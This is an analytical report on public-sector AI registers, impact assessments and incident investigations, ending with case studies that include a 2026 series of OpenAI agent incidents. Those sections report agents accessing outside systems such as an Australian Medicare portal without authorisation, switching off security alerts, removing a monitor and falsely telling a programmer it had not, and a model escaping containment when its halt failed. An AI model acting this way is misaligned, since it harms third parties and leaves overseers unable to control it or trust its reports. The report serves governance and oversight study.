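A public register is a list of the AI systems a government uses, usually with a short entry for each. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records from national and international collections and sorts their contents into 23 fields, such as the system's name, its purpose, the responsible organisation and people's role in its decisions.

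The US federal inventory was the largest, with 3,611 records, and had the most fields, with 21 of the 23. It was also the least complete, with departments filling in an average of 54.9% of the available fields. The Dutch register had 1,507 records that were about 84% complete, and the UK's had 133 that were more than 99% complete. Singapore's was fully complete but had only eight fields.

Completeness can be a misleading measure. An average US record has about eleven or twelve completed fields, more than a fully completed record from Singapore. A hospital could achieve a high completion rate by deleting the difficult questions. Das and Guha therefore distinguish fields that a register lacks from fields that a department has left empty, which at least show the reader that information is missing.

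Few registers cover what happens when a system makes a mistake. Only the US inventory has a field for appeals, and only the US and Dutch registers have one for risks. To compare the registers, the researchers combined questions about human review, human intervention and the final decision into one field for human involvement. This is reasonable for 17 differently designed collections, but a completed field could refer to a nurse who approves every allocation or to a manager who looks at a monthly report. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much control people have.

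The registers also omit many systems. Das and Guha compared several registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a collection that covers many European countries. They could match only six of the 133 records in the UK register with the collection's 135 UK records, and only nine of the 1,507 records in the Dutch register with its 168 Dutch records. The true overlap may be larger, because the same system can appear under different names and the researchers counted only matches they could confirm. Even so, a system's absence from a national register doesn't show that the government isn't using it.

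Canada's federal register, first published in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, but the entries rarely explain how those employees learn to interpret the results or recognise failures. One system helps border officers identify high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the matches the system flags.

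The fields that the researchers list include the system's users, data sources, developer and results, but none for training or oversight, so a department could complete all of them without mentioning its overseers. The thin entries are therefore better evidence of a badly designed form than of bad oversight, and they do not show that the border officers lack training. Similarly, a "yes" about overrides in the Employment Insurance assessment does not show that officers ever use them, or use them well.

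Impact assessments can give more detail than the register, but few are public. Das, Tessono and colleagues cite a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a published government assessment. Some of the 303 may not have needed one, since Canada's directive covers only systems that make or support decisions about people. The proportion is still very low for a country that requires departments to publish their assessment results.

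Registers also differ in whether anyone checks the entries. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), UK central government departments must publish records of their algorithms, but no regulator reviews the records and there are no penalties for failing to update them. Under China's system, companies with public-facing services must give regulators a security self-assessment and can't launch if they fail to meet the requirements. The public sees only a brief summary.

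Outsiders in the UK can read a fairly full entry but have no direct power to correct it. Chinese regulators do have that power, but the public can't see what they examined. Hospitals could combine the strengths of both systems by publishing their oversight entries and giving an independent body the authority to demand evidence for them.

### What providers and deployers told the EU's rights agency

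People who build and use AI may know more about their safeguards than they write down, so the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, with examples from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

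None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. One organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin called it an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the right to asylum. Overseers will find it difficult to check an unspoken premise, because nobody has told them what would count as a breach.

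The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to prevent harm. They mentioned training staff with videos, sending doubtful results for manual review, and letting staff decide not to use the system when they thought it unreliable. Some also made the system produce more false positives and told staff they had done so, to keep staff from trusting the output too readily. This could work, but every false positive takes time to check, and nurses on a busy ward might start dismissing correct warnings too.

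In most cases, FRA could not establish why an organisation had chosen a particular measure, how effective it was, or whether anyone had studied or tested it. This is the most important finding for an impact assessment because an organisation that relies on people to catch errors should be able to explain why it expects them to succeed. Ben Green argues the same in his critique of oversight policies, and these interviews suggest that many organisations could not give that explanation.

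Another measure they mentioned was to tell staff clearly that final responsibility was theirs. This may make staff more careful, but without extra time, information or authority, it could also turn them into the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

Testing is also not enough if nobody has to act on the results. One employer measured its system for bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new processes, measures or policies. For every planned test, the hospital's assessment should name a person who must decide what to do about the result and set a deadline for the decision.

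Most of the interviews took place in 2024, before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied and when there was no official template. Some organisations may have improved since. The sample is also too small to show how common any practice is, and an interviewee may not have known about a test a colleague had run. But the interviewees were involved in developing, using or assessing AI in sensitive areas, so if they knew of no evidence that a safeguard worked, the overseers probably knew of none either.

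Several interviewees wanted a template or checklist, though those in law enforcement were divided on whether a fundamental rights assessment was necessary. A template will not supply missing expertise, and FRA cites a pilot of a Dutch assessment form in which some participating government organisations lacked the expertise to complete the process.

### What the human rights institutions recommend

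The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) has made ten recommendations to the European Commission on fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). It wants people with expertise in fundamental rights to take part in the assessments and warns against leaving the work to data protection officers alone. It also wants deployers to consult the people affected, repeat the assessment throughout the system's life and publish the findings in public registers.

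These recommendations would help with problems an accuracy check misses. A rights expert who looked at HEROS might ask why patients from low-income backgrounds leave early, even if the system predicts their departure correctly. She could also ask whether the hospital needs the system at all, a question ENNHRI wants deployers to answer before they plan safeguards.

None of the ten recommendations is specifically about overseers. A hospital could follow all of them and still leave the night site manager without a key to the bed office. The hospital needs both the rights expert and the ward staff to work on the oversight entry, because the expert knows which harms matter and the staff know what they can do at night.

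### Whether the records are just paperwork

Das, Tessono and colleagues warn that registers can turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". Pi and colleagues cite other critics who call such publications "transparency theater" and argue that they can create unwarranted trust. If these critics are right, a longer form could make the problem worse. Staff would spend time on it, managers would point to it when something went wrong, and the public would assume that someone had checked it.

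The Employment Insurance assessment gives this objection some support. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions. Three were about benefits or the reasons for automating. The others were about why the effects would be reversible and brief, and why the system would have little impact on people's rights, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. Faster service is a reasonable answer to the first three, but it does not explain why wrongly closing a claim would do little harm.

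Record-keeping can also change the work it is meant to describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisations first look for the parts of a system they can record, then develop ways to track them. On a hospital ward, managers can easily count overrides but not the warnings nurses give each other in the corridor. If managers look only at the count, nurses may start recording overrides for the sake of the figures and stop mentioning problems that have no field on the form.

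In a survey by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, only 15% of participants agreed that their organisation was failing to record something it should or would prefer to record. Most records may be adequate, or people may be so used to the fields they have that they don't notice what is missing. The results are consistent with either explanation.

More forms are also a burden. One interviewee from a public benefits organisation told FRA that "we're somewhat drowning in all the well-meaning guidelines". A hospital can reduce this burden by copying the oversight entry from the staff rota, training records and test results it already keeps, instead of writing a new description every year.

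The main reply to the objection is that outsiders can find gaps only in records they can see. The department published its answers, so anyone can notice the repeated paragraph and the missing access controls. Because Canada's federal register is public, researchers could likewise compare it with what immigration lawyers already knew and see that it has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool IRCC has used since 2018 to summarise visa applications. IRCC maintains that Chinook is based on Excel and isn't AI.

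Outsiders can also use a register entry to start an investigation. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers worked with different groups of stakeholders to examine the safety of a decision-support tool listed in a city's algorithm register. An assessment can also change an organisation's plans. ENNHRI gives the example of Rotterdam, where an assessment concluded that a fraud detection system should not be used because of doubts about its transparency and legality.

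Researchers can point out gaps in a UK record, but no regulator has to respond, so the gaps may remain. The EU's arrangement is more promising. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation they need for their work, and can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system. ENNHRI counts at least 15 national human rights institutions with these powers, though they will need enough staff and technical knowledge to use them.

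According to FRA, EU deployers that have to register their use of a high-risk system must also publish a summary of their FRIA in a public database. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, so the public will learn less about systems in these areas, including some that affect people most. Here, the bodies with access to the full documents have to do the checking that journalists and researchers do elsewhere.

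On balance, the objection is a reason for organisations to write more specific entries, not to stop publishing them. "Nurses oversee the system" is almost impossible to disprove. "The night site manager can halt HEROS within two minutes, and last did so in a test on 3 December at 02:00" is easy to check, and a false version would be risky to publish. The hospital should also show the entry to ward staff before publishing it, because they would immediately notice practical obstacles, such as the door to the bed office being locked at night.

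## What accident and incident investigations show

After a serious accident, investigators can often obtain logs, emails and staff interviews that readers of an impact assessment never see. From these, they can work out when a fault began, who noticed it and what that person could do about it.

The four cases concern a test car, a stockbroker, a welfare department and an AI developer. The broker and the welfare department used ordinary automation that followed rules written by people, but they still needed competent overseers, a final decision-maker and a way to stop the system.

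### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reconstructed the crash second by second.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had to watch the road and the driving system, take over in an emergency, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and report anything unusual on a tablet. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

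The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

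From then on, the software worked as Uber had designed it. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so the software held off braking for the first second of an emergency, without alerting the operator. It then braked hard only if it could still prevent the crash within its braking limits. Otherwise it slowed down gradually and sounded an alarm, so the operator got this alarm only when the software could no longer prevent a crash by braking. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, so they could not help either.

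A record of built-in controls like the one for HEROS would have been more useful than a training entry, which would not have revealed any of this. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. In a record of controls, Uber would have had to write that the operator gets no warning in the first second of an emergency, and that the alarm sounds only once it is too late for the software to brake. A reader could then see that safety in a sudden emergency depended on the operator never looking away.

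Uber also did little to make sure that operators were watching. It regularly reviewed video of the road to improve its software, but it rarely used recordings from the camera inside the car to check on operators. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, according to Fortune (2019), while other companies, such as Cruise, used two. The tablet had made monitoring simpler, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard.

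The assessment should have recorded who decided to remove the second operator and on what evidence. It should also have recorded how often someone checked the video of the operators and what the latest check found. Infrequent checks would have been worrying because the company relied on one person's attention in an emergency.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of measures against their growing inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and only the operator faced criminal charges. A county attorney found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment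 and received three years' probation.

This partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The operator had a real chance to prevent the crash and so bore some blame, but the company had chosen the braking design, the crew size and the level of supervision. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, made the Volvo systems available again and let its software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Both the second operator and the Volvo systems had been available to Uber before the crash.

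### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, the automated system that routed its customers' orders to stock exchanges sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, traced the fault to an installation error in which a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and new orders accidentally activated it. The function broke each order into smaller ones and should have stopped once it had filled the original. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, and it had not retested the function. The server produced over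 four million trades from 212 customer orders.

Staff at Knight could have found the error before it lost the firm any money. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An impact assessment's entry on alerts would have had to record who reads such messages and what that person does next.

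When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw unusually large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The risk screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology staff looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made things worse because those servers also held the old function and began to use it. Returning to an earlier version can therefore be dangerous if nobody has tested doing so, and the hospital's record shows that it has never tested this for HEROS.

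In terms of the time-to-stop formula, detection was quick when the market opened, and deciding what to do seems to have taken much of the 45 minutes. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An assessment could have exposed this gap with one entry recording who may disconnect the router, at what size of unexplained position, how long that takes, and when someone last tried it.

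The SEC also noted that a second technician's check could have found the missed server. That check would have taken little effort, but no assessor can list every possible installation mistake. A tested way to halt the system would have limited the damage from this mistake and from many others.

To comply with a market access rule, Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but it had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed. Canada's yes-or-no questions about overrides have a similar weakness.

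In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, although the rule required him to certify that the controls themselves complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. They all believed that Knight was in compliance, but their signatures provided little evidence about the router.

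Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. After any incident, an assessment should therefore record which other systems or wards could fail in the same way, and who checked them.

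Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC (2013) announced. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme, begun in 2015, that calculated welfare debts automatically. It claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

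The Department of Human Services compared the income people reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Previously, an officer normally investigated a mismatch and could ask an employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch. If the person did not respond, or could not supply the details, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

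Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and would calculate a debt. Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, so an annual average could not prove that she owed anything.

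Previously, an officer would have noticed this while investigating. Without that investigation, recipients had to find the department's errors themselves, sometimes using payslips from several years earlier. An oversight entry recording who checked a debt before the department claimed it would have shown that often nobody did.

The Royal Commission's findings about senior officials concern the final say over whether to average income in this way. Before the scheme began, lawyers in another department had warned that the method would not be consistent with the law, but the government went ahead without changing the law. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in court but kept using the method on other people.

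The Commission found that the head of the department did nothing of substance when she received information indicating that the scheme was illegal, and that she failed to obtain legal advice. It also criticised ministers. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful.

An assessment could have recorded who accepted the legal risk, on what advice, and which events, such as a tribunal ruling against the method, would reopen the decision. The person named would then have had to explain in writing after each ruling why the scheme should continue. The explanation could still have been poor, but later ministers and investigators would have known who gave it.

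### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents caused a series of incidents in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, for example, its models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

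In the best-documented case, OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to study public spending on medicine. On 19 June, the agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

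Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Services Australia runs Medicare.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team identifies and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
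| The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI's security team discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so someone needed to watch it as it worked. Coker quotes a security researcher, Ax Sharma, who warns that if a leading AI company cannot detect in real time that its own agent is probing someone else's system, organisations that use agents should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

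The 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew. The timeline has no entry between the internal record and the email, so it does not show who decided when to tell Australia or why it took so long. OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia noticed it almost 36 hours later in a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability.

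The agency could have moved faster, but OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. It named four Australian agencies whose websites its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

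### Incident notification as an entry

An assessment of that research agent would probably not have listed Services Australia among the people and organisations affected. The agency was not a customer and did not know the agent existed. Assessments of agents that can reach outside systems therefore need a notification rule that covers third parties as well as customers.

Such an entry should specify:

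- who decides that an incident has to be reported, and who does so in that person's absence
- the deadline, counted from when any employee first learns of the incident
- whom to contact, including how to find the right person at an organisation with no existing relationship
- what counts as having told them
- who informs the national authorities and the public

The fourth item would have made a difference in Australia. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, which counts as notification if sending an email is enough. If someone had to acknowledge the email, OpenAI would have had a reason to telephone the same day.

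The right deadline depends on the possible harm. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will generally have at most 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the authorities. That duty would not have covered this breach, but it is a useful comparison, since OpenAI took at least 29 days. An organisation can send a short first notice before it understands what happened and add the details later. This will occasionally cause a false alarm, but that is a minor problem compared with leaving a vulnerable website open for another month.

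For HEROS, the software company might have to phone the hospital's 24-hour IT desk within four hours of learning that an update has made the system's predictions too short. The IT desk would tell the bed manager or the night site manager, who would confirm receipt and decide whether to halt the system. The hospital also needs a rule for telling patients who may have gone home too early, and a named doctor to call them.

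### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 3 October, an OpenAI agent working on an internal coding task switched off security alerts. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor and told the human programmer that it had not. OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that agents had started software without monitoring in several other cases.

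OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents and had no satisfying explanation for them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The first agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have followed an ordinary instruction too strictly. It may instead have a tendency to evade monitoring. The difference matters a great deal for how OpenAI should train its models, but in both cases the overseers lost information they were relying on.

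An alerts entry reading "a monitor reviews every session" would have been false without anyone at OpenAI intending to mislead. The entry should also record who may change or switch off the monitor, whether the agent can do so, and how an overseer would learn that it was off. Because the agent's own reports are poor evidence, as the second case shows, a separate system should check that the monitor is running and alert a person if it is not.

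The agent version of HEROS would need the same protection. If it could edit the ward's alert settings while updating the bed plan, a nurse might take the absence of alerts to mean that all was well. The administrator should remove that permission and then test that the agent can't change the settings.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI also had to decide whether to keep training more capable models. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls the next pause the second in three months.

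The second pause came in late September, ended on 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also links the pause to a separate escape on 20 September, when a research model got online from a closed training environment. This was the run that took two and a half hours to stop, although staff had responded to the alert within minutes. According to TechSpot, the stop function failed. OpenAI built Control Room afterwards.

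In this case, monitoring worked but the halt failed. A controls entry giving the date and duration of the last halt test under the conditions of a real training run could have exposed the problem before a model got online. If nobody had ever tested the halt, the blank field would also have been a warning.

OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont. This is a reasonable public promise but would be a weak assessment entry, because it does not specify who has to be confident or which safeguards would be enough. A better entry would name the person who can end the pause, list the tests that must succeed first and include any objections. The hospital's rule for restarting HEROS is similar.

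During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The delay is evidence that staff could influence a release. The assessment would also need to record what the bar was, how far the model fell short, and who decided to wait, so that a later reader could judge the decision.

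OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, alongside sections on technical safeguards and operations. An assessment should link to the findings of any such investigations, so that whoever approves the next training run knows what went wrong in the last one.

### Missing entries by case

The table shows entries that would have helped to expose each gap. Some of the organisations may have kept this information elsewhere.

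| Case | People | Final say | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | How often someone checks that operators are watching the road, and the latest result | Who removed the second operator, and on what evidence | What the car does in the first second of an emergency, and when the alarm sounds |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Who reads the router's error messages before the market opens | Who may disconnect the router, and at what size of position | How to halt the router, and the date of the last test |
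| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Who checks a debt before the department claims it | Who decided to continue, and on what legal advice | A block on debts that rest only on averaged income |
| OpenAI and Medicare, June 2026 | Who watches research agents that can reach outside systems | Who decides to notify outsiders, and by when | Monitoring during the run, and a confirmed contact for notices |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Who checks that the monitor is running | Who may switch it off | Settings that the agent cannot change |
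| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Who responds to an alert during training | Who may resume training, and after which tests | How long a halt takes in a real training run |

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how much each gap raises the risk. If nine out of ten brokers with a trading disaster had no halt procedure, but neither did nine out of ten brokers without a disaster, the missing procedure would not explain the difference. To estimate the risk, researchers would also need to study organisations that avoided accidents, including those with near misses in which an overseer stopped the system in time.

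Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The 97 emails at Knight stand out because the SEC knew which messages to look for, but on the day they were routine system mail that staff did not usually read. A fairer test is whether an assessor could have written the entry beforehand. An assessor could have asked Uber how its alarm worked and Knight how it would halt the router, but could hardly have predicted which server a technician would miss or which country's website an agent would enter.

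The evidence also varies in quality. The NTSB had data from the car and video of the operator. The SEC's findings come from a settlement, so no court tested them. Much of the information about OpenAI's incidents comes from OpenAI, although the Australian documents provide an independent check on when it notified the government.

Recording a problem in the assessment would not always have been enough. People at Uber already knew that the second operator had gone, and government lawyers had identified the legal problem with Robodebt before it began. In cases like these, the entry would have helped mainly if it reached someone outside the project who had the power to object.
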